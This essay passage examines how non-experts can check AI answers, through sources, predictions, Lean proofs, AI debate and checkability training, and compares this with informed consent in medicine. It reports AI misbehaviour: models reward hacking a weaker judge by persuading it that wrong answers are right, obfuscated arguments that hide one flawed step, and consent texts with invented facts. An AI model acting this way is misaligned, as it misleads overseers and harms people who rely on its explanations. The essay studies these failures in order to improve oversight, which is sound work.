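A link to a source is the most familiar aid a chatbot can offer for checking its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much links help. The researchers asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI whose responses they had prepared with real chatbots. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and each person saw each of these four combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

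| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

The first ratio is below 1 because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a useful aid should do. But even with sources alone, the ratio was only just above 1, so a reader's agreement was almost no evidence that Theta was right.

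One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which could explain some of this difference. The test was also favourable because all the links were real and relevant, whereas chatbots sometimes invent sources.

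Checking a source shows the reader whether someone else makes the same claim as the AI. The reader still has to trust that the source is right and that the AI hasn't left out better sources that disagree. The councillor's plan could correctly cite an official guide that approves chloramine as a disinfectant, but she would learn nothing from the guide about her town's pipes.

Reading sources also takes time. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with ChatGPT, had people judge claims about Wikipedia topics. Those who read ChatGPT's explanations got 74% right and took one minute per claim, while those who read the relevant Wikipedia passages got 73% right and took two and a half minutes. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had no help.

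More detailed sourcing doesn't necessarily change what busy people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that splits an AI's answer into separate claims and shows which ones the source papers support. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations. But they had limited time, and they relied on the AI's text just as much when editing it.

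A reader can also look for contradictions within the explanation, which requires no outside source. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. The inconsistent explanations all came from the same three questions, so something else about those questions may partly explain the difference.

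This check only shows whether the statements fit together. The reader still takes each one on trust, so a false but consistent account passes. As models become more consistent, readers will find fewer contradictions, including in wrong answers.

### Predictions the reader can observe

An explanation can also imply something that the reader will be able to check for herself. For example, it may imply that the laboratory should find more disinfectant on Mill Lane, at the far end of town, after the switch. The councillor would only have to compare two readings.

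How much she learns depends on how likely the result would be if the explanation were wrong. "Customers will remain satisfied" would tell her almost nothing, because most people wouldn't notice a change in their water either way. "Disinfectant on Mill Lane will at least double within six weeks" would be much better evidence if it came true, because that probably wouldn't happen by chance. The system should write the prediction down before the switch so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

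A successful prediction supports only the part of the explanation that implies it. The disinfectant level on Mill Lane could double even if lead were dissolving into the water, so she would still be taking the safety of the pipes on trust. The most important prediction is about lead, and if she tests it by making the switch, residents will have drunk the water before the result comes back.

The councillor can get an answer sooner in two ways. Engineers can dig up some of the town's old pipes, run chloraminated water through them in a workshop and measure the lead that comes out. This takes months, but it puts nobody at risk. She can also look for predictions about the present. According to the plan, chlorine runs low at the far end of the network, and she could check this against the laboratory's existing records before Thursday's vote.

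### Splitting an argument into small steps

Someone who can't judge a long argument may still be able to judge one step of it. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) has a model write its solutions to mathematics problems as self-contained steps. Each step states its goal and premises, and users can click to see which earlier steps it depends on. Users found this format more useful and easier to use than an ordinary reasoning trace, though their impressions may not reflect how many errors it helps them catch.

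Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when small checks add up to good evidence. In their example, an AI tells a conference organizer that a schedule has no conflicts, and she can't check every requirement. If the schedule breaks one of its 40 requirements, she has a 1 in 40 chance of finding the conflict by checking one requirement at random, and a 1 in 4 chance by checking ten different ones. Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error however the AI responds. Asking the AI to clarify something or to confirm that it's sure doesn't count.

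More checks aren't always better, because people make mistakes when they check. If someone does each check correctly 95% of the time and rejects the plan at the first failure, a sound plan may survive ten checks only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Zhang and colleagues proved their results mathematically and ran simulations in which one AI checked another, but they haven't tested the method on people.

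Small steps can also hide a flaw. Suppose a plan estimates the lead in the water by multiplying 20 quantities, each 10% too low. No one would object to any single step, but the final estimate would be about an eighth of the true figure. In a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some of the bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

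*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a worse case, called an obfuscated argument. An AI splits a question into many smaller ones and answers all but one correctly. Even an equally capable opponent may know the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it in a feasible amount of time. A novice who checks a few steps will almost certainly find nothing wrong and may come away reassured. She is trusting that the unchecked steps are sound and that all the steps together support the conclusion.

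### Proofs that a machine has checked

In mathematics, a computer can check every step. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If Lean accepts the proof, it doesn't matter how long it is or whether a person or an AI wrote it. A proof checked this way is the closest thing in real research to the path through the maze.

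In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of quantum computers. Roughly, the theorem means that for yes-or-no questions, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't succeed by reading exponentially less of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reported that the company's system found the proof in less than three days of running. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

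Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, so someone has to read the statement and its definitions and compare them with the original claim. Small conventions can cause trouble. For instance, the counting numbers include no negative numbers, so when Lean works with them it treats 2 − 3 as 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction carelessly could be true for a reason unrelated to what its author meant.

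Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines, while the proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in November 2026 is about 17 million lines long. But only someone who knows the field can check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. A novice still has to trust an expert about what the theorem means, though no longer about whether the proof is correct.

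The experts who understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof can also explain why the theorem is true and perhaps use the same ideas elsewhere. A Lean certificate alone doesn't give anyone that understanding.

Proof checkers would help the councillor very little. An engineer could prove that a dosing schedule never exceeds the legal limit in a mathematical model of the network. But the number of lead pipes would be one of the model's assumptions, and if it were wrong, the water could be dangerous even though the proof was valid.

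### Two AI systems before a weaker judge

When no proof is available, a second AI system can look for flaws in the first one's answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable systems defend opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. A false answer has to contain a mistake, the opponent gains by pointing to it, and the judge has to settle only that point. If one system told the councillor that few lead pipes remain, the other might direct her to the building permits for the east side. She would still face Goldman's problem of rival experts, but the argument is supposed to end at something she can check.

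The judge still has to trust that the opponent would have found the worst flaw. If both systems overlook lead solder, the judge won't hear about it. An opponent can also fail to expose an obfuscated argument.

In one of the first experiments with human judges, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading short debates between people didn't make judges significantly more accurate. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about a story that only the AI debaters could read. The judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, but the debaters could show them evidence they would not otherwise have seen. Other experiments found that debate helped less, or not at all, when the judges had the same information as the debaters.

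*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with 68 people, some of whom accepted mainstream science and some of whom doubted it. After a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, people judged 70.1% of claims correctly, up from 63.2% before it. After they talked to a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for a randomly assigned answer, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate had a clear advantage among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics the advantage was under five percentage points and not statistically significant.

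The comparison favours debate because the single adviser was wrong about half the time. The detailed results imply that people reached the right answer in 84% of cases when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way with an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would have judged about 79% of claims correctly, compared with 70% after a debate. An adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate. People might behave differently with a more accurate adviser, but it's far from clear that debate would beat one.

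Recchia and colleagues ran an earlier, more realistic experiment with 192 people, who knew that the AI was right most of the time. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before chatting with it. This half got 73% of the questions right and the others got 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI alone got 75%. However, those who had read both sides did better on the questions the AI got wrong, which fits the small advantage of two-sided explanations in the exam-problem study.

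The largest recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had more favourable results. It recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or talked to a single adviser that argued for an assigned answer. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to the adviser.

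The first group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its gain may be a return to a more typical score. The final scores differ by about nine points, but the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so a rough margin of error for that difference is 15 points. This is reasonable evidence that the debates helped their readers, but little evidence that they helped more than an adviser would have. After a debate, people were still wrong about 42% of the time.

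Combining several people's votes after a debate raised accuracy to 62.5%. Discussing the debate with other readers did not improve accuracy. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but one small model's accuracy fell from 72% to below 50%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results, at least for AI judges. In the study, one model solved programming and logic problems, a second criticized each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which often just summarized the objection as if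 it were testimony. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one good objection.

If the same is true of people, the councillor needs only one objection that she can check. For example, if a critic says the 1987 pipe survey skipped the east side, she can look it up in the town archive. If the critic says the plan ignores corrosion chemistry, she has to rely on the critic instead of the planner.

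### Training models to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker reader can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with school mathematics. They trained a small model to recognize correct solutions, and a larger one to write correct solutions that the small model accepted. The larger model also practised writing wrong solutions that looked right, which gave the small model harder examples to learn from. People with little time then found the larger model's honest solutions easier to check. The drawback, called a "legibility tax", was that a model trained this way solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct.

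*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses two models to avoid the legibility tax. One solves the problem, and the other, a "translator", rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the same answer. This didn't reduce accuracy, but whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check remains to be tested.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used a critic during training instead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge that wrong answers were right, so its score from the judge kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they added a critic that earned points for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best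 accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers.

In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated mistakes properly. People tend to prefer longer explanations too, so a human judge might need similar protection.

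All three projects used mathematics, where researchers can tell whether the answers are right. A reader can check the steps of such a solution, but she is trusting that what a small model can easily check is also easy for her to check. With a water plan, a clear layout also can't supply missing facts about the pipes.

### What the councillor could check

Before Thursday, without learning any chemistry, the councillor could:

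- ask the system for the sentence in each cited source that supports its claim about lead, and see whether the sentence mentions pipes like the town's;
- compare the figures in the two pages with one another and with the town's own records;
- look up whether the laboratory's chlorine readings really are low at the far end of the network;
- ask a second AI system for its single most serious objection, in under 150 words, along with a document that would show whether the objection is true;
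- have the plumber inspect the pipes at 20 addresses that she picks at random.

The last of these is the most informative. Suppose the plan assumes that 2% of houses have lead pipes and she fears the real figure is 20%. If the plan is right, the plumber has about a 67% chance of finding no lead at any of the 20 houses (0.98 to the power of 20). If her fear is right, the chance is about 1%. Finding no lead would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 58 in favour of the plan's figure, compared with 1.44 for the best explanation in the exam-problem study.

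She has to choose the addresses herself, since a supplier could choose houses with new pipes. The plumber will see only the end of the pipe that enters each house, so he could miss a lead section under the street. She would still be trusting the system about solder and about whether 2% is few enough. But if he finds lead at four of the 20 houses, she can vote against the plan without checking anything else.

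## Informed consent without full comprehension

Even if the plumber finds no lead, the councillor will still be taking the chemistry on trust. Patients do the same when they agree to an operation or join a trial of a new drug. A doctor explains what is involved, and the patient has to decide without being able to check most of the explanation. Medicine is the longest-studied case of experts explaining things to novices. Doctors need consent from people of every level of education, and researchers can test afterwards what those people understood.

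### What consent requires

Informed consent is permission that a person gives freely after learning the relevant facts. It has four main parts:

- disclosure, in which a doctor or researcher explains the purpose, risks, likely benefits and alternatives;
- comprehension, which means that the patient understands this information and sees how it applies to her;
- voluntariness, which means that nobody coerces or deceives her;
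- a decision to agree or refuse.

She also needs the mental capacity to decide.

The 1947 Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors for experiments on people, made voluntary consent a condition of medical research. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, participants had to consent without coercion, fraud or deception, and with sufficient understanding of the study and its risks. Under international guidelines, researchers must now ensure that participants adequately understand the material facts. But *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving ‘understanding’ in informed consent*, which quotes this rule, finds no agreed definition of "understanding". Courts have applied a similar standard to ordinary treatment. *Improving Consent Documentation in the Medical Intensive Care Unit* cites a 1994 US ruling that even when disclosure is legally proper,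 the patient must understand what the doctor is saying.

Clinical trials involve some ideas that are new to most patients. Suppose a hospital invites Daniel, a retired bus driver who has had a stroke, to join a trial of a drug that might prevent another. A computer will randomly assign half the participants to the drug and half to a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. Neither Daniel nor his doctor will know which he is taking. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so if one group has fewer strokes, the drug is probably the reason. It also means that nobody will choose Daniel's pill based on his needs.

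### What trial participants understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people who had faced a decision about joining a clinical trial, including some parents deciding for their children.

| What participants needed to know | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
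| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% |
| What randomization is | 52.1% |

Results differed a lot between studies, and the margin of error for randomization runs from 41% to 63%.

People scored lower on several topics when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list. Tam and colleagues suspect the lower scores are more accurate, because a person can pick the right option without having thought about it. Forgetting seems to explain only some of the errors. People questioned later were less able to name a risk and knew less about confidentiality, but the delay made no clear difference on the other topics.

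Comprehension was also lower among some of the people with the most at stake. Critically ill patients were less likely to be able to name a risk or understand the benefits. People with less education were less likely to understand placebos, randomization or their freedom to withdraw.

None of these figures improved significantly over 30 years. Tam and colleagues suggest that people may have reached the limit of what they can take in, that trials have become more complicated, or that researchers haven't tried hard enough to explain them. The analysis may also have been too weak to detect a gradual improvement. The journal retracted a 2024 update of the meta-analysis (*Retraction*, 2025), so the 2015 figures remain the safer estimate.

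In *The reality of informed consent*, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) reviewed 14 studies that used questionnaires to test patients' knowledge. They conclude that only a small minority understood placebos, randomization and risks. But their own table shows that about half of the participants or more understood randomization in six of the eight studies with figures for it. The figures ranged from 10%, among rheumatology patients in Argentina, to 96%, in one group of volunteers for an HIV vaccine study in the United States.

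Some of this spread probably comes from the tests. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) examined 148 studies and found only three high-quality measuring tools, which did not include the most commonly used questionnaire. The pooled percentages are therefore rough, but the 52% figure would have to be very wrong for understanding to be anything like general.

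### Mistaking research for treatment

In 1982 Paul Appelbaum and colleagues reported on interviews with psychiatric patients who had joined research projects without understanding how research differs from treatment. They called this mistake the therapeutic misconception. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, define it as a failure to understand that research exists to produce general knowledge, whether or not the participants benefit. Daniel would be making this mistake if he thought the hospital put him in the trial because its doctors had worked out that the new pill would suit him.

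A person can know many facts about a trial and still misunderstand its benefits and risks. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a study of 50 American cancer patients. All of them knew they were taking part in research and 90% knew they could leave, but only 20% understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks.

Someone who knows she is in an experiment can still be far too optimistic about it. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* calls this therapeutic misestimation, a term from Horng and Grady, and gives the example of a professional violinist who greatly underestimates the chance that a trial drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips. Horng and Grady regard therapeutic misconception as always ethically problematic, because the person is wrong about what kind of activity she has joined. How much a misestimation matters depends on its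 size and on the person, so the violinist's error would do less harm to a singer.

Tam and colleagues report a pooled figure of 62.4% for participants with no therapeutic misconception, but they counted people as free of it if they knew that success was uncertain. That is closer to a test for misestimation, so the figure doesn't establish how many people understood what the research was for.

### Feeling informed

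People who haven't understood a consent form usually think they have. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) reports on 334 healthy American adults who were asked to imagine that they were patients considering a stroke-prevention study. Each person read one of three consent forms, assigned at random, and then answered 14 questions without looking back at it. The longest form came from a drug company's real trial. The simplified form had less repetition, shorter sentences and tables of risks, and the short one was based on a template from the US drug regulator.

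| | Original form | Simplified form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 7,080 words | 3,941 words | 1,376 words |
| Questions answered correctly | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomization | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Readers of the original and simplified forms felt almost equally well informed (last row), but readers of the original were less than half as likely to know the most common risk. The percentages imply that at least 62% of the original form's readers felt well informed but didn't know that risk (93.2% + 68.9% − 100%).

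Patients in real trials also overrate their understanding. In the Argentine study, 51.4% of participants rated their own knowledge as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. Atal, Dunne and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences*, questioned 15 pregnant women in an Irish diabetes trial, who averaged 92 out of 100 for how well they felt they understood and 72 for what they knew. The sample is tiny, and the 20-point gap has no clear meaning because the knowledge test gave half marks for answering "unsure", while the women rated their understanding on a five-point scale.

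Feeling informed may also be linked to giving consent. In *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, a study of men who had decided whether to join a prostate cancer trial, those who refused reported lower understanding than those who agreed. The difference appeared on every questionnaire item but was statistically significant for only four. Feeling informed may make people more willing to join, or people who have joined may prefer to think they knew what they were doing.

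As with the illusion of explanatory depth, people notice gaps in their understanding only when they have to use it. A doctor who asks "Do you understand?" is asking whether patients feel that they understand, and nearly everyone feels that way.

### When trust gets in the way

Hardwig argued that a patient can rationally trust a good doctor, but a patient who trusts his doctor may also stop listening to what the doctor tells him. *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* (Murphy, McCaughan and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 16 patients with incurable cancer in Northern Ireland and 18 of the doctors and nurses who had discussed trials with them. One patient had heard that a computer would assign the treatments at random, but believed it would take his condition into account and choose the more appropriate one. Another hadn't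 thought to question the trial because he believed the doctors wouldn't give him "something that's absolutely stupid". Staff described patients who agreed to take part and then asked which treatment the doctor would pick for them.

Some staff worried that patients joined the trials to please them. One imagined a patient doing Dr Smith's trials to "keep Dr Smith sweet". Most staff thought they had presented the trials in a balanced way, but patients remembered the encouraging parts.

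Murphy and colleagues couldn't measure from interviews how much trust lowers comprehension, because they had no group of distrustful patients for comparison and a dying person's hope for a cure could produce the same mistakes. Still, the mechanism makes sense. In ordinary care, someone who leaves the choice to a good doctor gets the treatment the doctor thinks best. In a randomized trial the doctor doesn't choose the treatment, so the patient can't rely on the doctor's judgment for that choice, however trustworthy the doctor is. Murphy and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider having someone other than the patient's own doctor act as the researcher.

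### What helps

Simpler consent forms help people understand more. In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, readers of the simplified form got 1.9 more questions right out of 14 than readers of the original. Shortening the form helped much less on its own, since the three-page form did no better overall than the 21-page one. A long form can hide important facts, but a very short one may leave them out. More readers of the three-page form than of the 21-page form wanted further information about the study's procedures.

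These readers had no illness to frighten them and never talked to a doctor, so the effect on real patients could be larger or smaller. The simplified form also didn't improve comprehension among people with less education, who needed it most, and nearly a third of its readers still didn't know the drug's most common risk.

Tam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which extended discussions and improved consent forms significantly increased understanding, but multimedia presentations didn't. Discussions probably help because a person can find out what the patient has misunderstood, which a video can't do.

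Doctors can also ask patients to repeat the information in their own words, which is called teach-back. It works like the open questions in the studies by Tam and colleagues, and it lets the doctor correct a mistake before the patient signs. If Daniel's doctor asks how the hospital will decide which pill he gets, and he says that she will choose, she knows what to explain again. As with other explanations, a question about a new case, such as "What would happen if you started bleeding?", tests understanding more thoroughly than "What are the side effects?"

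A patient who learns that a trial is randomized often still assumes that his assignment has a medical reason, so the therapeutic misconception may need its own explanation. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, tested "scientific reframing", which explains why trials work as they do. In hypothetical trials, it reduced the misconception without making people noticeably less willing to take part. This is encouraging because researchers sometimes fear that better-informed patients will refuse.

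### Consent with help from AI

A chatbot has unlimited time for questions, so it could in principle provide the longer conversation that doctors can't. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI in consent and found the results promising. But most of the studies assessed the AI's text without testing what patients learned from it.

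The review describes the results of three randomized trials in which patients used a version of ChatGPT:

- Before coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, patients who could question the chatbot understood the risks significantly better than those who had only the usual conversation with a doctor. They were about equally satisfied.
- Before a vasectomy, men who had used the chatbot needed 7.7 minutes with the clinician instead of 10.6. Clinicians rated these men's understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7 for the others.
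- Before knee replacement, patients who had used it were less anxious (10.5 against 12.8 on a standard scale) and more satisfied with the preparation.

Only the first result concerns what patients themselves understood, and the review doesn't say how large the effect was. The vasectomy ratings are clinicians' impressions, and Pietrzykowski and Smilowska warn that doctors may seriously overrate their patients' comprehension. Lower anxiety before an operation is welcome, but part of it could be false reassurance if the patients understood no more than before. All three trials used models that companies have long since replaced, and Dababneh and colleagues had some concerns about bias in each trial.

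Other studies also measured whether people felt they understood. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes one in which more than 80% of people said they understood better after reading GPT-4's summaries of cancer trial forms. Dababneh and colleagues mention another in which 94% of patients found GPT-4's answers about radiotherapy easy to understand. Those answers scored 24 on a 100-point readability scale, below the minimum of 60 that health writers should aim for.

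AI-written consent documents can be more complete than doctors' own but contain errors that the doctors don't make. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent*, three specialists compared consent information for 70 rheumatology patients without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written it. The texts by DeepSeek-V4-pro, a recent model, had a median quality score of 60, compared with 50 for the doctors' texts. However, 27.1% of the AI texts contained invented information, while none of the doctors' texts did.

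Patients would find some of these errors hard to notice. According to *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a 2024 study found that ChatGPT's consent letters for cosmetic surgery described every complication as "rare", including the common ones. The word makes the letter easier to read and a patient more likely to agree. Simplification can also make descriptions of risk worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a Korean study of liver surgery in which AI editing made the documents more readable, but reviewers judged their descriptions of risk to be worse. None of the document studies in that review showed that patients understood more. Laypeople may be poor judges of such texts, since *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* reports that medical specialists were generally more critical of AI-simplified forms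 than readers without medical training.

### Whether consent needs comprehension

If valid consent requires comprehension, much existing consent is defective. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska accept this and call current practice "ethically questionable, if not explicitly flawed". They argue that consent respects a patient's right to decide for herself only if she knows what she is agreeing to. For example, a patient who believes that her doctor will pick her drug hasn't agreed to let a computer pick it.

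Several philosophers think that valid consent requires much less than full comprehension. Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2003 that researchers must disclose the facts and should try to help people understand them, but that full comprehension is a goal and not a minimum condition. A duty to inform someone doesn't imply that her agreement is void if she fails to understand the information.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill regard consent as a waiver of particular rights. A surgeon may not normally cut anyone open, and a patient who consents lifts that prohibition for one operation. On their view, asking for consent protects people from coercion and deceit, so it depends more on honest communication than on how much the patient retains. *Advance research directives* similarly treats consent as a declaration, an act that changes what other people may do. Resigning from a job is another such act, and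 an employee who resigns without understanding how it will affect her pension has still resigned.

Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich separate what a researcher must disclose from what a participant must understand. The participant has to understand that someone is asking for her permission, that she can refuse, and what she would be permitting. The researcher has to disclose more than that, because he would be improperly controlling her decision if he hid a serious risk. But if he explains the risk clearly and she chooses not to pay attention, he hasn't controlled her decision.

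Daniel's case tests both positions. His doctor tells him the truth in plain words, gives him a week to think and assures him that he'll get the same care if he refuses. Daniel agrees to take part. A researcher then finds that he knows that the pills are experimental, that they could cause bleeding and that he can stop whenever he likes. But he doesn't know what a placebo is, and he thinks the doctor will choose his pill.

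On the demanding view, Daniel's consent is defective. This explains why the case is uncomfortable, since he may be giving up something he cares about, a doctor's choice of treatment, without knowing it. But the view also implies that the hospital should turn him away unless somebody can teach him about randomization. Hospitals that did this consistently would exclude roughly half the people who now join trials, and disproportionately those with little schooling. Daniel could reasonably object that he had made up his mind and that nobody had the right to overrule him.

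On the permissive view, Daniel's consent is valid. He knew he could refuse, he knew what he would be swallowing, and nobody lied to him. If he has a bleed, he can't complain that the hospital gave him the pills without his permission. This seems right, but suppose that as he signs he says, "I'm glad you'll be picking the right one for me," and the doctor lets it pass. She is then taking advantage of a mistake she knows about, which is hard to distinguish from deceit. Researchers also know from the pooled figures that about half of participants misunderstand randomization, so they should expect mistakes like Daniel's. Even on the permissive view, they have a reason to check whether participants understand it.

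Brown (2024), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, uses a distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Pugh that helps to settle when the mistake matters. Some beliefs are "decisionally necessary", meaning that they must be true for the decision to be the person's own. A man can't autonomously choose a vasectomy without knowing that it will make him infertile, but he doesn't need to know how the body makes sperm. For Daniel, a true belief about who picks the pill is decisionally necessary if he joined only because he trusted his doctor to pick it, but not if he would have joined anyway. A test of general knowledge can't show which is the case, but the doctor can find out by correcting him and asking whether he still wants to join.

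The permissive view also justifies less of current practice than it might seem to. About a quarter of participants in the studies by Tam and colleagues didn't know that taking part was voluntary, or that they could withdraw. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants understood that participation was voluntary, but only 21% of rural ones did. Consent from people who don't know they can refuse doesn't meet even the lowest standard in the debate. A researcher with only ten minutes should probably first make sure the patient knows he can refuse.

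### What carries over to AI explanations

Daniel's poor understanding is less dangerous because other people are protecting him. An ethics committee had to approve the trial before he heard of it. His doctor has a duty to act in his interests, he can sue her for negligence, and a regulator can take away her licence. *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* describes two goals of consent, respecting people's autonomy and protecting them from harm. When a patient in an emergency can't understand much, others can still provide much of the protection.

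An AI system has no licence to lose, and nobody can sue it. Its supplier may have promised the user very little, and may earn more if she goes ahead. So the argument that a patient can safely consent with little comprehension doesn't apply to someone who accepts an AI system's advice on her own. It applies much better to a patient whose doctor has used the system, checked its advice and taken responsibility for it. Even this safeguard has limits, because, as Brown points out, medical expertise is often deficient and patients in practice find it hard not to defer.

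The permissive view also relies on patients being told the truth. If Daniel's consent form had been one of the AI texts with invented information, he would have consented based on false information, even though nobody had tried to deceive him. A rule against deceit doesn't cover this case well, because it was written for people who know what they are saying. Hospitals would need a stricter rule that makes whoever gives a patient an AI-written explanation as responsible for its accuracy as if they had written it.

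The freedom to refuse carries over to AI only sometimes. Someone who asks a chatbot about a treatment can ignore the answer, but a loan applicant can't refuse the bank's method of assessing her and still get the loan. The bank explains its decision afterward and doesn't ask for her permission.

Almost all of the findings about comprehension also apply to AI explanations, because they concern readers, not doctors. A clear AI explanation will probably make people feel well informed whether or not they know the most important risk. Like a careful doctor, a system could ask the user to say in her own words what might go wrong. Before the vote, the councillor could have the system ask her three such questions about the plan, though it may not judge her answers reliably.

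### Accepting a risk for oneself and for others

Suppose the trial drug has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious bleed. Daniel may accept that risk because he is more afraid of another stroke, because he wants to help future patients, or for a reason he can't put into words. He is entitled to be braver or more careless than other people would be, because the risk is to his own body.

The councillor has no such freedom. If the switch has a 1 in 100 chance of putting lead in the water, she can't justify it by saying she would drink it herself. The residents haven't waived anything, some of them are babies, and most will never read the two pages. Her election gives her the authority to weigh risks on their behalf, but it doesn't make her own taste for risk a reason they have to accept.

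Parents are somewhere in between. They can consent to some risks for a child, and they will suffer badly if things go wrong, but the child bears the physical harm. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska mention a single study suggesting that mothers deciding for their children were more determined to understand a trial than adults deciding for themselves, and the mothers were right to be.

An overseer therefore needs better grounds for approval than a patient does. Daniel's consent is valid even if he understands little, because the decision was his to make. But the residents were relying on the councillor to examine the plan, so her approval is of almost no use to them if she understands little of it. She is more like the ethics committee than like Daniel. Some committee members may not follow the pharmacology, but at least one must, and the committee can send a protocol to an outside expert before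 it votes. The council can likewise postpone its vote if it can't get the plan to a chemist by Thursday.

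## Explanations as grounds for a challenge

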